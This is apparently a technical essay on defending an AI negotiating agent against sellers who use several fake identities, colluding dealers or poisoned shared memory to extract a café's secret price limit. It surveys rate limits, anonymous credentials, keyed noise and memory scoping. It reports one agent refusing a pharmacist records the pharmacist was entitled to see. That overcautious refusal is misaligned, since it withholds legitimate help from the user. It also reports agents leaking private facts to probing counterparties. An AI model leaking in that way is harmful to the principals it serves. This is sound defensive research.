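A dealer can also set up subsidiaries, and five registered companies would give it five identities that pass a check on legal entities. The café could ask who ultimately owns each company, but it would need reliable ownership information from every country where its dealers are registered.

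Identity checks cannot stop separate parties from pooling information. Three real dealers who each test two prices and then compare answers learn as much as one seller who tests two prices under each of three fake names. In the cost test, *c* is zero because each dealer already has its own identity.

The dealers do have to share the gain. Only one of them will sell the machine, and each wants the sale, so a dealer might lie to its partners about what the café told it. Parties that don't compete can cooperate more easily. The roaster might tell a machine dealer what the café can afford in return for a commission. Dealers who use the same AI selling service may not need an agreement, because the service already has all their conversations.

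### The case against compulsory identification

Requiring identification shuts some people out of a market. The scheme in *Clear Human Web* relies on identity data in government-backed digital wallets, and it excludes residents of countries outside the system and anyone without a suitable personal device. A check can also cost more than the deal is worth. A $1 check would cost a hundred times the typical x402 payment, though it would hardly matter in the sale of a $5,000 machine.

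Anonymity also has legitimate uses beyond letting a café hide its identity from its roaster. Friedman and Resnick give the example of online support groups for illnesses such as AIDS, whose members need to hide their condition from people they know.

Identity systems can themselves leak information. Binding Agent ID publishes a list of each user's agents. If the café registered one agent to buy ovens and another to find premises, an oven dealer could guess that the café was about to open a second branch. In *Clear Human Web*, the credential names its issuer, so a credential from a national issuer reveals which country the person comes from. The issuer also knows who has asked for credentials, even if it can't see how they use them.

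The café could require a credential only from dealers who want to haggle, because haggling lets them learn how the delegate responds to different prices. Anyone could still send the delegate a written offer, and the delegate could accept a good one without asking who sent it.

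## What do limits on rate and total disclosure prevent?

An identity check lets the café's delegate count each dealer's questions, but the owner still has to decide what to cap and when to reset the count. Suppose the delegate honestly answers no more than two test prices. That cap could apply to each session, to each dealer permanently, to each week, or to all questions about the café's maximum price, whoever asks them. The last is a disclosure budget, a cap on the total information about a secret that an agent may release.

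This table shows how narrow a range the seller can reach around the café's $6,000 maximum:

| Two answers per | One seller, several visits | Three fake dealers | Three real dealers who pool answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session | $94 by Saturday | $94 in an afternoon | $94 in an afternoon |
| Dealer, for good | $1,500 | $94 in an afternoon | $94 in an afternoon |
| Week, for everyone together | $94 in the third week | $94 in the third week | $94 in the third week |
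| Secret, for everyone together | $1,500 | $1,500 | $1,500 |

A good identity check would make the second limit work against the fake dealers, but not against the real ones. Only the limit per secret works against all three attacks.

A cap on the number of answers limits how many ranges the seller can tell apart, which is four after two yes-or-no answers. It doesn't limit the privacy loss, ε, because an honest "yes" to $5,000 rules out every lower maximum, and no finite ε allows that. If the delegate randomises its replies, the owner can set the budget in ε instead. With a total of 0.5, for example, a seller who starts out 50% sure of a guess about the owner's maximum could become at most 62% sure.

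### When a delay is enough

A seller who needs *k* answers to learn a secret, and can get only *r* a week, has to collect them over *k*/*r* weeks. The weekly limit works if the secret expires before the seller has all *k* answers.

A limit of two answers a week works best for secrets that expire quickly. Suppose a rival dealer's offer lapses overnight, and the seller knows only that it is between $4,000 and $6,000. Two answers narrow the range to $500, and the seller can't learn more before the offer lapses. The café's maximum matters until it buys a machine. If that takes two weeks, the seller gets four answers, which narrow the range to $375. But what a month's beans are worth to the café may stay the same for years, and the seller would get 104 answers a year, so the weekly limit alone wouldn't keep that value secret.

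If a weekly limit resets every Monday, a seller can ask two questions late on Sunday and two more just after midnight, which would narrow the rival's offer to a $125 range. Counting questions over the previous seven days avoids this.

### Counting uses without names

One inquisitive dealer could use up the whole week's allowance under a limit that everyone shares. A weekly limit for each dealer is fairer, but the delegate would normally have to recognise the dealers to enforce it. Anonymous rate-limited credentials remove that need. Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez (2026), in *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography*, specify one design in a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards. In the café's market, it could work like this:

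1. A dealer's software picks a random secret number and sends the marketplace a scrambled version, with a proof that it followed the rules.
2. The marketplace returns a credential tied to that number, which it never sees.
3. For each use, the software takes the next value of a counter that starts at 0. It computes a tag from the secret number, the counter and a public label, such as the name of the café and the week.
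4. It sends the tag with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the marketplace that a statement is true without revealing anything more. Here the statement is that the dealer holds a valid credential, computed the tag correctly and kept the counter below the limit.
5. The marketplace checks the proof, refuses any tag it has seen before and stores the new one.

*STAR* (2026) gives a compact formula for the tag in schemes of this kind:

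tag = F(period, counter, secret key)

F is a pseudorandom function. The same inputs always give the same output, but without the key the outputs look random.

With a limit of two, the counter can only be 0 or 1, so each credential has two valid tags per week. The marketplace can't tell that the two came from the same dealer. A third use has to repeat a tag, so the marketplace refuses it and learns that two of the uses came from the same holder. The next week's label produces two new tags. Some schemes allow harsher penalties for overuse, such as the one in *Lattice-Based Dynamic k-Times Anonymous Authentication with Attribute-Based Credentials* (2025), where a service can trace users who exceed its limit and revoke their access.

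Because of this anonymity, the café's delegate can't tell that the dealer now asking about $6,500 asked about $5,000 yesterday, so it can't recognise a search. Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, apply such credentials to automated visitors on the web and accept that a site then can't keep a list of banned bots or audit what each one does.

A credential can also carry a hidden balance, which a site can raise or lower without learning the amount. Mozilla's *pact anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) proposes using this to give well-behaved visitors more access. A marketplace could perhaps deduct from the balance for each test price and restore it after a sale.

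#### What the issuer has to check

The limit applies to each credential, so a dealer who can get several credentials can exceed it. The cryptography doesn't prevent this. In the design by Yun and colleagues, the issuer can't tell whether two requests came from the same applicant, so it has to check applicants in some other way.

Mozilla argues that the limit has to be tied to something scarce, such as a paid subscription or a phone number, because otherwise an attacker can create as many identities as it needs. Rescorla and Barnes mention a $100 payment as one possible condition. At that price, the espresso seller could get six answers in a week by buying three credentials for $300. Learning the café's maximum is worth roughly $1,000, so the seller would still come out well ahead. A patient seller could buy one credential and get the same six answers by the third week.

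Mozilla expects an AI agent either to carry its user's credentials or to rely on its operator to vouch for it. Vouching is only as strict as the operator's sign-up rules, so a negotiating service with lax rules could end up vouching for all three fake dealers.

These designs are at an early stage. The IETF's document tracker lists a version of the credentials draft as expired, Rescorla and Barnes warn that their design has had little security analysis, and Mozilla calls its own a sketch.

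### Giving everyone the same noisy answer

The café could instead let dealers ask as often as they like and make the extra answers worthless. The delegate would compute its noise from a secret key and the name of the item:

noise = F(secret key, item)

If this comes to +$200 for the espresso machine, a delegate that would have opened at $5,000 opens at $5,200 in every session and with every dealer. Thirty-six dealers then learn no more from the opening offers they receive than one dealer would. The delegate needs no record of past conversations, because it can recompute the same figure each time.

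If the delegate drew separate noise for each test price, the seller could ask about $5,900, $5,901 and $5,902 and average the answers. Disguising the maximum once and bargaining only from the disguised figure is safer. Suppose the key sets that figure between $0 and $1,000 below the real maximum, and for this machine it comes to $5,600. The seller's halving search then leads to $5,600, however many names the seller uses.

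This relies on a general property of differential privacy. Calculations on an already protected value add no privacy loss, but using the private data again may (Lin, Wang and Zhang, 2026, *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents*). The stand-in resembles a lower ceiling an owner might set by hand, but its distance from the real maximum varies from item to item. A seller who learned the gap for one purchase therefore couldn't use it to work out the real maximum for the next.

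#### How fixed noise can fail

Diffix, a commercial system for querying private databases, used what its designers call sticky noise, meaning that a given condition in a query always receives the same static noise (*Diffix-Birch*, 2018). Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues (2018), in *When the Signal is in the Noise*, found that the system tied this noise to the wording of the condition, so rewording a question without changing its meaning produced fresh noise. Another layer of noise depended on which people matched the query, and so leaked information about them. An attack that exploited these flaws inferred private attributes with 93.3% to 97.1% accuracy on four real datasets, using a median of 304 queries per person.

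A negotiating agent could make the same wording mistake. If a language model labels the item "espresso machine" in one session and "two-group coffee machine" in another, the café has two stand-ins for the same purchase. The owner should use one fixed label for each purchase.

The noise also cancels out if it is the same for Friday and Wednesday delivery, because a seller can subtract one offer from the other, as with the delegate's fixed gap. Separate noise for each date would hide how much the café values earlier delivery, but a seller could then ask about many dates and average out the noise in the maximum.

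#### Evidence from disguised business prices

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets*, tested a similar choice between fresh and fixed secrets. Their setting was not negotiation but a company asking a cloud AI service for advice without revealing its real prices and costs. In the main comparison, 60 invented firms each sent 16 prompts. A secret map replaced the numbers with others in the same order. The simulated provider knew how the disguise worked and which prompts belonged to which firm, and it guessed the profit margin on one product. This table shows how often it came within five percentage points:

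| | After 1 prompt | After 16 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| New map for every prompt | 23.9% | 53.9% |
| Same map throughout | 23.9% | 24.4% |

A guess that ignored the disguised numbers was right 20.0% of the time. A more exact attacker raised its success rate from 24.4% to 30.0% against the reused map, though that gain could be due to chance.

Li and colleagues also tested multiplying each price by a new secret factor between 0.1 and 10. One disguised price leaves a hundredfold range of possible true prices. After *n* of them, the average width of the range, in natural logarithms, is

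2 ln(100) / (*n* + 1)

After 16, that is 0.54, so the highest possible price is only about 1.7 times the lowest.

Reusing a secret doesn't fix a flawed method of disguising prices and costs. When one factor multiplied both, a jacket that sold for $104.03 and cost $90.01 appeared as $195.47 and $169.13. The margin is 13.5% either way, so a single prompt revealed it.

#### When the maximum changes

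Suppose the café's owner raises the maximum from $6,000 to $6,400. With the same key and item, the stand-in rises from $5,600 to $6,000. A seller who sees both figures still doesn't know the maximum but learns that it went up by exactly $400.

The delegate could draw new noise whenever the maximum changes. That blurs the size of the change but gives the seller a second independent reading. One extra reading does little harm, but if the maximum for a regular purchase shifts by a few dollars every month, the seller gets 36 readings in three years, enough to cut an error of $300 to about $50. Small changes in the true values don't prevent this averaging. For most of the disguises that Li and colleagues tested with fresh secrets, the provider still gained from a longer history when prices and costs drifted by up to 5% between prompts. They didn't test reused secrets with drifting values.

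The café could also keep the old stand-in until the real maximum falls below it or rises by, say, $1,000. The seller would then learn something only on the rare occasions when the stand-in changes.

### Different precision for different dealers

The café may want to give its trusted roaster a more accurate figure for its budget than it gives strangers. If it adds independent noise to each figure, the privacy losses add up when the recipients share their figures with each other.

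*DProvDB* (Zhang and He, 2023) solves this problem for databases by adding noise in layers. The system computes one noisy answer, accurate enough for the recipient with the largest privacy budget, and adds more noise to it to make everyone else's. In the paper's example, Alice has a budget of 0.5 and Bob has 0.3. Together they can learn no more than 0.5 allows, because Bob's answer is just Alice's with more noise added.

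The next table compares the two methods for a group that starts at 50% and pools its answers (leaving aside the small allowance δ):

| Colluding group | Independent noise | Layered noise |
|---|---|---|
| Two recipients, with ε of 0.5 and 0.3 | 0.8 in total, up to 69% | 0.5 in total, up to 62% |
| Thirty dealers, with ε of 0.1 each | 3 in total, up to 95% | 0.1 in total, up to 52.5% |

Suppose the noise in the roaster's figure has a standard deviation of $300, and the noise in each stranger's figure should have a standard deviation of $500. The delegate produces each stranger's figure by adding fresh noise with a standard deviation of $400 to the roaster's figure, since 300² + 400² = 500². If 36 strangers then average their figures, the error falls only to $307, because averaging removes most of the added noise but none of the $300 they all share. It would fall to $83 if the noise in each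 figure were independent.

But those strangers have almost reached the roaster's precision without the roaster's help. The most precise answer the system has prepared for anyone, including people outside the group, limits what any group can learn. When the café gives the roaster a larger budget, it therefore weakens its protection against everyone. If all the budgets are equal, the system needs no extra layer and gives everyone the same figure, as with keyed noise.

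Zhang and He's system also keeps a table of how much each person has learned from each part of the data. It rejects a query that would exceed the limit for that person, that part or the whole database. So it limits disclosure both per identity and per secret, but unlike keyed noise, it needs a reliable log.

### Offers have to end somewhere

No published experiment seems to have tested fixed keyed noise or layered noise in a negotiation. Rani tested noise in one, but drew new noise for every offer and reduced it as the offers converged.

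The main difficulty is that a negotiation has to end at a price, whereas a database can keep its answers noisy for ever. If the delegate's offers climb to the real maximum, the noise has to disappear, and the protection goes with it. Stopping at the stand-in keeps the real maximum protected but loses some deals. Suppose the real maximum is $6,000 and sellers' minimums are spread evenly between $4,000 and $6,000. A stand-in of $5,600 loses 20% of the possible deals but only 4% of the possible gains, because the lost deals are the ones with the smallest gains to share.

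If the owner approves a good machine at $5,800 as an exception, the dealer learns that the owner's maximum is at least $5,800. The exception therefore has to count toward the limit on total disclosure.

### Using up the budget on purpose

A total budget limits what everyone together can learn about the café's secrets, so anyone can use it up. Under a limit of two answers per secret, a rival café could ask two pointless questions first, leaving the delegate unable to answer honest dealers' questions about that secret. If replies are randomised and each dealer uses 0.1 of a total ε of 0.3, the delegate can answer three dealers but must turn away the fourth.

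Zhang and He describe an accidental version, in which an outside analyst who asks first uses up the budget before the company's own staff can use it. They give each analyst a share based on how much the company trusts that analyst. The café could likewise reserve part of its budget for dealers it knows. Equal shares for strangers would be less useful, because a rival using several names could claim several shares.

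A privacy budget is much harder to exhaust when answers are fixed. Once the delegate has committed to a stand-in of $5,600, it can give a thousand dealers answers derived from that figure without further privacy loss. When an ordinary budget runs out, the delegate needs a fallback that doesn't depend on the secret, such as inviting written offers and leaving the decision to the owner.

### What a refusal gives away

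Suppose the delegate refuses to discuss any price within $250 of the café's maximum. The seller, who already knows that the maximum is between $5,000 and $6,500, asks about $5,900 and gets a refusal. The maximum must then be between $5,650 and $6,150, a range of $500. An honest answer about $5,750, the middle of the original range, would have left a range of $750.

Gadotti and colleagues make a related point about databases. When too few people match a query, an error message reveals that the system suppressed the answer. If the system returns zero instead, the attacker can't tell whether it suppressed the answer or the noise happened to produce a zero.

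The delegate should therefore base its refusals on the number of questions asked or how much of the disclosure budget has been used, never on how close a price is to the secret. Even then, a newcomer who finds the budget exhausted can infer that other dealers have been asking, unless the delegate has given everyone the same standard reply from the start.

### Posting a price or asking for sealed bids

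The café may not need to bargain. It could announce that it will pay $5,000 for a certain model and buy from the first dealer who accepts. Every dealer would see the same price, and further questions would get the same answer.

If sellers' minimums are spread evenly from $4,000 to $6,000, half of them would accept. The café would gain $1,000 from each deal, or an average of $500 per seller approached. Bargaining that always ends in an even split also gives it $500 on average, but produces a deal every time. Against a seller who has already extracted the café's maximum, bargaining might earn it almost nothing.

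The posted price can also reveal the café's maximum. Under these assumptions, the best price is halfway between $4,000 and that maximum, so a seller who knows the rule can calculate that the maximum is $6,000. This doesn't help the seller with this machine if the café refuses to change its price, but it may help with the next purchase. The café also has to stick to its posted price, because if it raises the price whenever nobody accepts, dealers will learn to wait.

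Sealed bids let dealers name the price instead. Each sends one offer by Friday noon, and the café takes the cheapest if it is below a secret ceiling. Nobody gets an answer before the deadline, so dealers can't use the café's answers to run a halving search. But the bids must be binding. Otherwise one seller could bid $5,000, $5,500, $5,900 and $6,400 under four names and withdraw each winning bid in turn. The café would accept the first three and reject the fourth, revealing that its ceiling is between $5,900 and $6,400. A refundable deposit would make those withdrawals expensive.

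Both methods work better for buying a standard machine than for negotiating a contract with many terms, where the two sides may have to talk to learn that one cares about delivery and the other about the warranty. The café could take sealed bids on price first and then let its delegate discuss the other terms with only the winner.

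## What should the agent remember, and about whom?

A limit of two answers per secret works only if something counts the answers across sessions. If the delegate forgets every conversation, the seller gets two new answers in each session. A delegate that remembers everything can keep count, but its memory then contains the café's maximum, its deadline and every dealer's questions, and one careless reply could expose several of them.

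Much current software offers only these extremes. According to *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), frameworks for teams of agents either share all memory, which leaks private information, or give each agent a separate store, which stops the agents from learning from one another. The café can avoid both extremes by counting what it has disclosed without storing the secret next to the count.

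### Counting answers without the secret

Suppose dealer A asked about $5,000 and heard "possible", and dealer B asked about $6,500 and heard "too high". The café could keep its disclosure record in three parts:

| Part | Contents | What it reveals about the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Dealer A's entries | $5,000: possible | It is at least $5,000 |
| Dealer B's entries | $6,500: too high | It is below $6,500 |
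| Total | Machine price: 2 of 2 answers used | Nothing |

No entry contains the $6,000 maximum, but the two dealers' entries together show that it is between $5,000 and $6,500. The delegate should therefore read only the entries for the dealer it is talking to. An ordinary program should keep the total and control whether the delegate may answer another test price.

That program has to check and update the total in a single step. Otherwise, seven dealers who ask at the same moment might all get an answer when only one was left. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* names simultaneous updates as one of the two main difficulties with shared memory.

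The total also misses anything the delegate volunteers. If the delegate mentions the Monday opening while discussing delivery, the program adds nothing to the total because no test price has triggered it. A second model could read each outgoing message and log the facts it finds, but it would be hard to decide how much of the budget a hint should use.

### Which records belong in which conversation

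Memory scoping means limiting which stored records the delegate can read, based on the principal, counterparty and deal. This table shows one possible set of rules for the café, which shares its negotiating service with the bakery. "Yes" means the delegate can read the record during that conversation, not that it may repeat it.

| Record | Café's owner | Dealer A, machine | Dealer B, machine | Roaster, beans | Any deal for the bakery |
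|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real maximum for the machine, $6,000 | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Stand-in for that maximum, $5,600 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The café opens on Monday | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| What the delegate told dealer A | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| What the delegate told dealer B | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Prices the café has paid for beans | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
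| Total answers used on the machine | Yes | Program only | Program only | No | No |

If dealer A later offers a grinder, the delegate can still read what it told dealer A about the machine, because dealer A already knows that. The delegate can't read the machine's stand-in, because it doesn't need it. The owner can also ask for delivery by Friday without telling the delegate why.

### Deciding before the model reads anything

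Giving the delegate every record and telling it to follow the rules in this table is an unreliable safeguard. In the MemJoin tests, a stronger privacy instruction barely reduced disclosure with one of the two memory systems.

Alternatively, a program can choose which records the model sees before it runs. *Authorization Before Context* argues that any later check comes too late. Even if a secret is removed from the reply, the model has still read it, and a reply can look acceptable even when the model had forbidden information. In bargaining, a delegate that has read about the Monday opening may concede faster without ever mentioning it.

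The paper's rule gives each record an audience, meaning the people who were present when the agent recorded it. The agent can use the record only if everyone in the current conversation belongs to that audience:

current participants ⊆ audience of the record

If the delegate discusses warranties in a group email with dealers A and B, it can use the record later with either dealer alone. But it can't use a record of a private talk with dealer A when writing to both dealers, because dealer B wasn't part of that talk. If the software can't tell who is present, it lets the delegate use only public records. Searching for a record by name returns "not found" whether the record is forbidden or doesn't exist.

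In 79 synthetic scenarios, no forbidden fact reached the model's context. The paper acknowledges that this result holds by construction, because a fixed membership test determines which facts can enter the context. The scenarios therefore check that the software applies the rule correctly, but not how well the rule suits real conversations.

#### Notes made from other notes

*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026) extended the rule to summaries. If a summary can't be split, only people who were in the audience of every source may see it.

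This would have helped with the café's bread oven. The installer heard the delivery date, and the insurer heard the lender's name. A summary combining the two would have only the owner in its audience, so the delegate couldn't read it while talking to an oven seller. But the delegate also couldn't read the delivery date unless the owner explicitly released it for that conversation.

Liu tested the extended rule on 10,000 simulated histories involving several people. No forbidden item entered any of 200,000 contexts, whereas an ordinary search that ranked records by relevance alone put forbidden items into 82% of its contexts.

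The rule also made the search more useful. With it, the top five results included 30 percentage points more of the facts the participants were entitled to use. In the ordinary search, forbidden facts about other people could take up some of those five places, and the rule's advantage grew as the number of such facts increased.

It does block some harmless uses. If dealer A warns the delegate that a certain pump often fails, the delegate can't use that warning when dealer B offers a machine with the same pump, unless the owner releases the record first.

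#### Labels and permissions

The audience rule relies on the messaging service to identify who was present. *AIM* (Johnson, Kumankumah and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model to label each new record as private or public. The search index excludes other users' private records before ranking the rest.

They tested this system on MUMBench, a set of 672 synthetic interactions with 93 users in coding, customer support, education and travel planning. The best model, GPT-5.4, chose the expected label 96.0% of the time, and the weakest, Llama-3.3-70B, 89.5%. The filter can't correct these errors, so it would let every user retrieve a private record mislabelled as public. A 4% error rate may be tolerable for travel tips, but one wrong label could expose the café's maximum.

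A private record in AIM is private to one user, here the café. The label stops the bakery from reading the record but doesn't separate the café's dealings with dealer A from those with dealer B. Johnson and colleagues also warn that users can put false information into public memory. A seller who signed up to the same service might plant an inflated market price there.

*Collaborative Memory* (Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes more detailed permissions. Its system keeps some records private to one user and shares others selectively. Each record lists the agents that contributed to it, the resources they used and a timestamp. The system represents permissions as graphs that link users, agents and resources, and these links can change. For example, if the café stopped trusting one of its agents, the owner could remove that agent's links, and later searches would reflect the change.

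The system takes those links as given, so somebody has to keep them correct. *Authorization Before Context* adds that Rezazadeh and colleagues evaluated how useful their system was for tasks and did not check the model's context for forbidden records.

#### How current products divide memory

Products commonly separate memory by customer, not by the other party to a conversation. *Authorization Before Context* reports, citing the developers' documentation, that the agent-building tools LangChain, Mem0, Zep and Letta divide memory by user, agent, session or namespace (a named section of a store). OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, two personal agents that people run themselves, keep one store for all conversations and restrict only who may talk to the agent.

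Separate accounts, like those of ChatGPT and Claude, would keep the café's delegate from seeing the bakery's records. But the café's conversations with all its dealers would still be in one account. The café could use a separate namespace for each dealer and deal, but it would then need a shared program to count disclosures across them.

### Checking the reply afterwards

A service can also check the model's reply before sending it. *Harness-MU* (Fan, Nie and Dai, 2026) combines such a check with separate conversations. A program first looks up what each user may see, and a model plans how to respond to each user. Separate agents then write the replies. Finally, another program searches each reply for protected text and replaces the whole reply with a refusal if the recipient isn't authorised to see that text.

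They tested this on the access-control part of Muses-Bench, the benchmark in which colleagues try to get protected information out of a shared agent. Both scores run from 0 to 1:

| Model | Privacy, ordinary agent | Privacy, Harness-MU before final check | Privacy, Harness-MU after final check | Utility, ordinary agent | Utility, Harness-MU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.926 | 0.932 | 1.000 | 0.597 | 0.989 |
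| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.940 | 0.939 | 1.000 | 0.697 | 0.991 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 1.000 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.715 | 0.992 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.995 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 0.257 | 0.589 |

Planning and separate conversations made the agents much more useful to authorised users but hardly changed privacy. The final check accounts for nearly all the improvement in privacy, but its perfect score is less impressive than it looks because the check and the privacy score both search for the same protected text, ignoring only differences such as capital letters. A reply containing "six grand" instead of "$6,000" would pass the check and also be scored as private.

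For a price, the check could even create a leak, because its refusals depend on the secret. If it blocks every message containing "$6,000", and the delegate repeats each price a dealer asks about, the standard refusal will appear only at the exact maximum. (Fan, Nie and Dai didn't test this attack.)

### Usefulness, access control and forgetting

*GATEMEM* (2026) tested whether agents with shared memory can be useful while also controlling access and forgetting on request. It contains 91 long simulated episodes set in hospitals, offices, education and households, with about 13 people in each. These people add facts, change who may see them and ask the agent to forget some of them. The agent answers a scored question at each of 2,218 checkpoints.

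This table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4. The three figures are the percentage of legitimate questions that the agent answered properly, the percentage of access tests it failed, and the percentage of forgetting tests it failed:

| How the agent used its memory | Medical | Office |
|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the prompt | 91.4 / 10.4 / 2.3 | 89.6 / 33.9 / 4.5 |
| Search by relevance | 64.8 / 25.0 / 7.9 | 74.0 / 29.8 / 9.5 |
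| Search with access rules | 37.1 / 10.9 / 4.0 | 76.0 / 19.9 / 6.3 |
| Mem0 | 38.1 / 28.1 / 5.6 | 40.3 / 16.4 / 14.4 |

Adding access rules to the search reduced access failures in both settings, but in the medical episodes it also cut the share of properly answered questions from 64.8% to 37.1%. In one example with the older GPT-4o-mini, the agent refused to show a pharmacist a medication list the pharmacist was entitled to see.

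Giving the model the whole history produced the best overall score for most combinations of model and setting. The people in these episodes changed permissions in ordinary conversation, so an agent could miss a rule if its search missed the message that set it. *GATEMEM* found that searches returning few records often left out evidence needed for safe refusals as well as for correct answers. The benchmark didn't test the audience rule, which doesn't depend on the model finding the messages that set permissions, so the result may not count against hiding records from the model.

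The whole-history approach also leaks too much to protect a valuable price limit. If each of seven dealers had an independent 10.4% chance of extracting the café's maximum, there would be a 54% chance that at least one would succeed.

Some of the failures resemble answers to test prices. In one medical case, a relative asked whether a patient's chart was for dermatology or for a sexually transmitted infection, and an agent using Mem0 replied that it was dermatology. Similarly, a memory system that blocks requests for "the maximum" may still let the delegate confirm that $5,900 is possible.

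### Deleting a secret and its copies

Once the café has bought its machine, the owner might delete the $6,000 limit, but the agent may already have copied it into summaries. Chen, Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this copying with made-up codes in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*. They hid the codes in chat histories, had the agent extract key facts from each session, deleted the codes and then tried to recover them.

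The deletion test used 50 histories. When Chen and colleagues deleted only the original text, the codes were still recoverable in 21% of cases with Gemma 3 12B and 22% with GPT-4o-mini. With no deletion, the figures were 21% and 20%, so deleting the original had no clear effect. Recovery fell to zero when they rewrote the summaries from the cleaned text, erased the affected text everywhere, or replaced the code with a redaction mark.

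Summarising had already removed many of the codes. In a larger test with 500 histories, attackers recovered 73% of the codes from Gemma when it used full transcripts and 29% when it used key facts. Its accuracy on ordinary questions about the user fell only from 57% to 52%. But a budget might survive summarising more often than a random code, because it looks worth keeping. Chen and colleagues also counted only exact copies of the code, so their method would miss a paraphrase.

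Notes can keep influencing an agent even when it can't retrieve the information they were based on. Lin, Wang and Zhang describe an experiment in which notes based on a withdrawn company policy still affected decisions after the system had blocked the policy itself. Similarly, if a delegate had saved "be flexible up to $6,000" as "be flexible with this dealer", deleting the $6,000 limit wouldn't remove the advice to be flexible.

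If the same limit will apply to the next purchase, the café should keep its disclosure total when it deletes the secret. Dealers keep what they have learned, so resetting the total would let them get new answers on top of the old ones. The café can keep the total without keeping any dealer's name or messages.

### Giving the model a hint instead of a record

The delegate may need to use a private fact without reading it. *DP-MemView* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a trusted program reads the private records and chooses a "view", a general instruction from a fixed public list. The model that writes the reply receives only the view.

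For the café, the list might contain "press for a discount", "press for quick delivery" and a generic "negotiate normally". The program scores how well each view fits the private records, then chooses at random, favouring views with higher scores:

Pr(view) ∝ e^(ε × score / 2Δ)

Here Δ is the most that a change in the protected records can alter a score. Because the choice is random, even a view that fits the records perfectly doesn't prove what they contain. For example, if two views score 1 and 0, with Δ = 1 and ε = 0.67, the program chooses the higher-scoring one only 58% of the time.

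Each secret has a fixed privacy budget, and a choice based on private records uses part of the budget for every secret those records might reveal. A note about the café's loan might count against the budgets for both the café's deadline and its finances. Once another choice would exceed any of these budgets, the program returns the generic view, which doesn't depend on the records and so uses none of the budget.

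In one of the tested settings, the total budget is 2 and each private choice costs two-thirds. If a dealer starts out 50% sure that the café has a deadline, the most the dealer's belief can rise is:

| Private choices made | Total ε | Highest possible belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 66% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 79% |
| 3 | 2 | 88% |
| More requests, generic view only | 2 | 88% |

The guarantee covers the whole conversation, even if the dealer adapts each question to the previous answers. But memory won't help the delegate the fourth time it needs to know about the deadline.

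Kim and colleagues tested this on 320 pairs of invented memory stores that differed in one sensitive attribute, such as a health condition. After 16 exchanges, a classifier predicted from the replies which store the agent had used. Its performance was measured by AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect discrimination. The AUC was 0.84 to 0.94 when the agent read the records directly, and 0.79 to 0.89 when a filter removed sensitive text from the replies. When the agent used views, the AUC was 0.49 to 0.54.

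The views kept some of the benefit of memory. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how much replies used the relevant personal information, replies scored about 0.51 with the views, 0.38 to 0.43 with only generic views, and 0.49 to 0.53 with direct access to the records. All three models were small and are now old, and none of them negotiated.

The guarantee applies only if someone has listed every record that could reveal the secret. In the oven example, the owner didn't realise that the loan note helped to reveal a deadline, so the note might not have been listed. Lin, Wang and Zhang add that an agent that reorganises its memory over time would need a new analysis.

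### When one dealer has several names

Scoping by counterparty assumes that each name belongs to a different party. If one seller poses as seven dealers, the audience rule treats them as seven people. The rule stops the delegate from repeating to one dealer what it told another, but the seller has already heard it.

The rule can even help the seller by hiding the pattern of questions from the delegate. In each conversation, the delegate can read only one dealer's test prices, so it can't tell that the dealers' combined prices are closing in on $6,000. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* lists forged identities and identity-matching errors among the failures it doesn't defend against.

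A privacy budget for views has the same weakness if every name gets its own, so it too has to cover everyone who asks.

If two dealers might be the same party, the café's delegate should keep their records separate so that it doesn't reveal one honest dealer's offer to another. The program should still count their questions together, because a single seller using both identities could otherwise get twice the allowance.

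### What the current deal requires

Scoping protects secrets that have nothing to do with the current deal, such as the bakery's limit or the price of beans. It can't hide the limit on the machine, because something has to use it to decide whether $5,900 is acceptable.

Applied strictly, the audience rule would keep even the $5,600 stand-in from the delegate while it talks to a dealer, because the dealer isn't in the stand-in's audience. The owner could add the stand-in to the delegate's instructions for this deal, but the memory rules would then no longer protect it. A view such as "press for a discount" isn't precise enough to replace the stand-in.

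A separate program could keep the limit and approve or reject each price the delegate wants to accept. The delegate then couldn't reveal the figure, whatever the dealer asked. But each approval or rejection still helps the dealer narrow down the limit, so it has to count as an answer to the dealer too.
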